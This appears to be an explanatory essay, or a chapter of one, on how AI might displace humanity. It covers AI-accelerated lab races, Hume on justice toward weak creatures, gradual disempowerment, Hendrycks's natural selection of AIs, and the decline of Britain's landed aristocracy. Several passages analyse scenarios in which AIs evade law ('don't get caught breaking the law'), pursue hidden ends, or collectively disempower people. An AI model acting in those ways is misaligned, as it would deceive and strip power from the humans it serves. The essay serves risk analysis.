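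Cotra's assumptions can help to answer whether one company would pull away from the others, though she was not asking that question. Suppose two developers have equal computing power for experiments, and AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and the follower's five times. Because the rate of progress depends on the square root of labour, the leader's algorithmic efficiency grows at √2, or about 1.4, times the follower's exponential rate. If the follower's algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the leader's become 4.7 times as efficient, and the leader finishes the year ahead by a factor of about 1.6.

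Now suppose the follower has no useful AI help. The leader finds multipliers √10 (about 3.2) times as fast. While the follower improves threefold, the leader improves 32-fold and ends the year almost 11 times ahead. The need for experiments therefore limits the effect of a moderate advantage in AI researchers, but a competitor without any still falls far behind. Both examples keep the advantage fixed for the year, and a leader whose models kept getting better at research would gain a larger lead.

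The follower's access to good AI researchers therefore matters a great deal. Several companies now have models of about the same quality, so the first example is more realistic than the second. There are signs that OpenAI has sped up too. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. The improvement in OpenAI's scores on capability tests did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. Still, if two companies began improving faster in the same year, the speedup was not limited to one developer.

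The reason the race is close affects whether it will stay close. If competitors have kept up mainly by learning from one another, they may stay close as long as they can keep doing so. If they have made the same discoveries separately, the distance between them will grow as they accelerate, like the distance between the two cars on the motorway. The rankings of October and November fit both explanations equally well.

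A leader could also limit the spread of improvements by no longer releasing its best models. Rivals then couldn't train on those models' answers or use them for research, and they wouldn't know what had become possible. In the past, a company that did this would have given up most of its income. It would lose less if it could keep selling last year's model while its researchers used this year's. The unreleased models in METR's assessment show that a milder form of this already happens.

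Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. One company's figures can't show whether it is ahead of the others. But if its main competitors reported AI's share of their research in the same way, outsiders could see whether one company was handing its research over to AI much sooner than the rest.

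## Could AIs displace humanity even if no single AI rules?

A close race among developers makes it less likely that one AI will rule everyone, but AIs could still displace humanity collectively. Gorillas lost control of their fate to humans even though no single human has ever ruled all the others.

Both comparisons can therefore be right at once. Each AI might be like a person, held back by rivals about as capable as itself, while AIs as a group treat people much as people treat gorillas.

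Rivalry among the powerful can make things worse for outsiders. If two logging companies compete for a forest, neither gains by leaving trees standing, because the other will cut them down. Rivalry helps outsiders when a rival wants something from them. Mountain gorillas attract tourists to Rwanda and Uganda, so the governments there have a reason to keep poachers out. Whether people would be safe among many AIs depends partly on whether they would still supply something the AIs need.

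### An economy that leaves people out

In Yudkowsky's global scenario, many AIs trade improvements and none is in charge. He warned that people might have no part in this economy because they couldn't install the AIs' improvements in their own brains. He compared people to a country that bars foreign investment by law and can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours catch up with the leaders.

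Yudkowsky expected AIs to have a reason not to invest in people, because other investments would bring higher returns. Even if an AI could upgrade a human brain, upgrading another AI would probably be a better investment. Similarly, someone could in principle sneak into North Korea and open a convenience store, but the money would earn more almost anywhere else, so only a person who cared about North Koreans would bother.

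He did see one advantage in having many AIs, since they wouldn't all have to care about people. If one in a million cared, and each controlled an equal share of the universe, a millionth of everything would go to things people value. A millionth of the sun's output is more than a thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the caring AI would have to keep its share against rivals that devoted no resources to people.

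The investment argument explains why people might not share in the growth, but not why they would lose what they already have. North Korea is poor, yet it keeps its territory, partly because an invasion would do its neighbours great harm. People who had fallen far behind AIs might have no such deterrent.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume considered what people would owe to a rational species that lived among them but was far weaker in body and mind. These creatures could never resist people or make them feel their resentment, however badly they were provoked. Hume thought compassion would require people to treat them gently, but that people would owe them no justice. In his view, the creatures could have no property rights and would keep their possessions only with people's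 permission.

This follows from his view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. He thought nobody would need property if everything were as plentiful as air, and that after a shipwreck people may seize whatever could save them. When one side is powerless, the stronger side loses nothing by ignoring the rules, so the rules serve no purpose.

If AIs became powerful enough, people could be the weak creatures in Hume's passage. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, points out that Hume describes the relationship in social-sounding words, such as command, obedience and tenure, but denies that it is a society. On this reading, the members of a true society are roughly equal, and their interests help determine its conventions. People might likewise keep some rights on paper, and go on owning houses and signing contracts, under rules that no longer took much account of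 them.

Hume's main real example was animals, but he added two human ones. He wrote that Europeans had imagined their superiority put them in the same position toward Native Americans as toward animals, and had abandoned humanity as well as justice, which shows that gentleness is an unreliable substitute for rights. His other example was women, whom men in many countries had reduced to something like slavery. Hume thought men were strong enough to maintain this if they stayed united, but that women could usually break up the alliance with charm and persuasion.

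His explanation is dated, but it suggests how weak parties might protect themselves when the strong are divided. They need to offer something that some of the strong value more than the alliance. In a world of many AIs, people would be safer if some AIs had a use for them.

At present people are nowhere near as weak as Hume's creatures. They own the data centres, can cut off the electricity and can refuse to buy what AIs make.

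### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose this power without a fight and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They do it deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
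3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law and then use the new law to get richer.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to influence events or even to support themselves.

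No AI in this argument has to want power, and each could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

The second kind of influence in step 2 is easy to overlook. A factory owner who needs workers has to pay them enough to live on, whether or not he cares about them. If machines can do all the work, only his kindness or the law gives him a reason to pay anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than ever. If disempowerment is absolute, people can no longer get what they need, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

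Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. But if AIs write much of what people read, and also read and repeat what other AIs write, ideas could spread without benefiting their human readers.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore their citizens entirely. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd has to negotiate with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

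Norway is an encouraging exception. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, its army and its oil platforms, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens.

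People without jobs have the same vote as everyone else, which is another reason to doubt that influence depends on work. But every democracy so far has needed its voters' work, and a government that tried to take the vote away from pensioners would also face opposition from the millions of workers who share that right.

The argument also depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled when it could do nine jobs in ten, people in the remaining jobs might gain influence, since a strike by a few irreplaceable workers can stop everything. Those workers wouldn't necessarily use their influence to benefit everyone else, but people as a group would still supply something essential.

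### Competition as natural selection

Hanson expects competition among AIs to keep any one of them in check. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) also expects many AIs, because different users need different skills and several systems can work at once. But he argues that competition among them could produce AIs that care little about people.

According to Hendrycks, natural selection needs only three things, none of which is specific to biology:

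- **Variation.** AIs differ from one another, for example in their goals or their ability to plan.
- **Retention.** New AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what worked.
- **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of AI spread faster than others.

He thinks AIs will meet all three conditions and that selection will tend to favour selfish ones. An AI is "selfish" in his sense if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs gets to mate with their mother sooner, so the behaviour spreads even though no lion is trying to spread its genes.

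Hendrycks gives the example of one AI instructed "don't break the law" and another instructed "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has all the first one's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of AIs have the second instruction and that their numbers grow 10% more than the others' with each round of replacement. They would be a majority after 49 rounds, or about four years if firms replaced their AIs every month.

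Dog breeding is also a form of selection, and it produced animals that mostly suit people because people chose which dogs bred. Customers might similarly choose AIs that serve them well. Hendrycks replies that an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. He adds that people also spread things that harm them, such as Nazism, an idea that promised to benefit Germans and led to the deaths of millions of them.

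The lawbreaking AIs in the illustration would also lose their advantage if fines exceeded the profits from breaking the law, and the law-abiding AIs would spread instead. Hendrycks proposes measures of this kind, more careful design of AIs' motives, and institutions that reward cooperation. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition altogether, but says the amount required would be unprecedented.

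The dog comparison holds as long as people decide which AIs get copied, because an AI then needs human approval to spread. It fails if firms hand those decisions to AIs, which Hendrycks expects to happen gradually as years pass without mistakes and human checks come to seem like a waste of money.

### Would trade and law protect people?

Hume also had a more hopeful account of how justice spreads. A family needs rules to live together, and families that form a society need rules that cover them all. When separate societies find it useful to deal with one another, the rules extend to them too. People and AIs might come under shared rules in the same way if they gain from trading with each other.

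Comparative advantage means that people could gain from this trade even if AIs were better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that they could earn enough to live on. Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run and does as much bookkeeping in that time as ten people. Nobody would pay a human bookkeeper more than 10 cents an hour. Earning $10 would take at least 100 hours, so a person who needed $10 a day to live could not earn it by bookkeeping.

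The result is very different if computers are scarce. If AIs have so much valuable work that an hour of their time sells for $1,000, the bookkeeper's hour is worth up to $100. Trade therefore protects people best when AIs are scarce, but developers are spending enormous amounts to make more of them.

People may always prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer. But if only other people buy these services, they just pass money around among themselves, and they still need some way to pay for things they don't produce, such as electricity.

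Hanson's answer relies more on law. He thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants, who would inherit much of its culture and many of its institutions. He has compared a future among far more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values or want their labour, but they do need them to respect property. If the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property, they would be reluctant to weaken those laws by robbing people.

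This answer is stronger than it may seem. Young workers could easily overpower pensioners and take their savings, but they almost never do, and a worker who supported it would put her own savings at risk once she retired. AIs might have a similar reason for restraint, because each generation of AIs could expect a better one to replace it. Restraint toward people would set a precedent that the newest and strongest don't take everything from those they surpass.

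But pensioners also have children who love them and votes that politicians want, and every worker expects to be old one day. The argument also assumes that AIs would need human law to deal with one another. Yudkowsky suggests that they might instead read each other's source code to check that a partner will keep its promises. Nobody can read a person's mind that way, so AIs might naturally leave people out of their agreements. Robbing people would then do little damage to the rules that AIs rely on.

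### Would AIs need different minds?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, suggests that people could offer AIs a different way of thinking. Like Grace, he thinks humans succeeded mainly through cumulative culture. He expects that AIs could develop a culture too, but argues that groups reason better when their members disagree. A scientist tends to look for evidence that supports her own theory, while her rival looks for flaws in it, so together they test it better than either would alone. AIs would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and in good enough conditions to work on questions that interest the AIs.

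Levy admits that AIs might simulate diverse views themselves, but thinks it may be more efficient to use the diversity that already exists. Hendrycks objects more bluntly that although a jury may judge better than a single expert, a jury of adults and toddlers doesn't.

A made-up example shows when each comparison is right. Suppose copies of an AI answer a question correctly 90% of the time and all make the same mistakes, so together they count as one vote, no matter how many there are. Two people who judge independently get one vote each.

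| How often each person is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92.8% |
| 60% | 79.2% |

People who are right 80% of the time improve on the AI's 90% accuracy. People who are right only 60% of the time make the result much worse, so the AI would do better to ignore them. Levy himself says people would be more valuable to AIs if they didn't fall too far behind. He hopes they would keep up by adopting the AIs' cultural innovations, but this would be hard if most of those innovations were improvements to the AIs' own minds.

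His argument is fairly convincing for the near future, because today's leading models have similar training and share many weaknesses. Even then, it gives AIs a reason to keep only enough people for a useful variety of opinions. That might take a few million people, not eight billion, and they would be more like consultants than rulers.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Grace doubts that AIs would collect the wealth they create. A person won't work without a wage, but an AI will, so its owner can keep everything it earns. An AI that writes advertisements might slip in a line that serves its own ends, but it would gain far less power that way than by earning and saving money. In this future, people contribute by permitting the use of the machines, land and energy they own, and they don't have to work.

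Britain's landowners were in a comparable position before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the farmland, which made up most of the country's capital, and they controlled Parliament. Industry needed huge investments in mills, canals and railways, and the landowners had the money. Yet within about 150 years they had lost most of their power as a class, without being overthrown.

One reason was that the most profitable kind of capital changed. A mill took up little land, and an owner who put the profits into more mills could become richer than the local lord. A landowner who saw this could buy shares in industry, but many of the fastest-growing firms were new and funded their growth from their own profits, so they had few shares to sell. Similarly, a person who invests in every large company on the stock market today still misses most start-ups in their early years.

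Landowners also had trouble charging the new firms as much as the firms could afford. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent to take most of the surplus. But they didn't know what a cotton mill would earn on the same field, and if they asked for too much, the mill owner could go to another landowner.

Political power followed economic power, though slowly. In 1832 Parliament gave more seats to industrial towns. In 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept grain prices, and therefore farm rents, high. In 1911 it took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws.

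A small difference in growth rates is enough to cause such a decline. In the table, which uses made-up numbers, the owners start with 90% of all wealth.

| | Industrial economy | AI economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the old owners' wealth | 1% | 80% |
| Yearly growth of all wealth | 3% | 100% |
| Years that pass | 100 | 20 |
| The old owners' final share | 13% | 11% |
| Their final wealth compared with the start | 2.7 times | 127,000 times |

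In both cases the owners become richer but lose their dominant position, which is relative disempowerment. The AI economy produces the same decline in a fifth of the time, but it also makes the owners extremely rich. They might not mind much as long as they can still afford land and energy.

Landowners did best if they had something that industry needed. Those with coal under their fields were paid for every ton mined. The Grosvenor family owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and it is still one of the richest families in Britain. Similarly, people who own power stations or chip factories might do well until AIs can easily build their own.

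The comparison with AI is weaker because the mill owners who overtook the aristocracy could legally own property, and AIs can't. If an AI company outgrows everything else, its profits go to its founders and shareholders, so wealth passes from some people to others. For humanity as a whole to lose its wealth, AIs would need property rights, or human owners would have to lose control of what they own. Most customers want an AI that follows instructions, so there is little commercial reason to give AIs their own wealth.

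Losing control is easier to imagine. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a small stake in thousands of companies has very little influence over each one. If AIs ran those companies in ways that no shareholder could follow, people could own the whole economy but have very little control over it.

Many people would also own almost nothing. Human ownership of AI wouldn't protect people whose only asset was their ability to work, unless a government taxed the owners and shared out the money. These people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

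The aristocrats also had a way into the new economy. An earl's son could become a company director, train as an engineer or marry a banker's daughter, and he kept his legal rights because the new elite wanted the same rights for itself. People who can't adopt the improvements that AIs share with one another would have no such way in, so they would depend even more than the aristocrats did on the law continuing to recognise their property.
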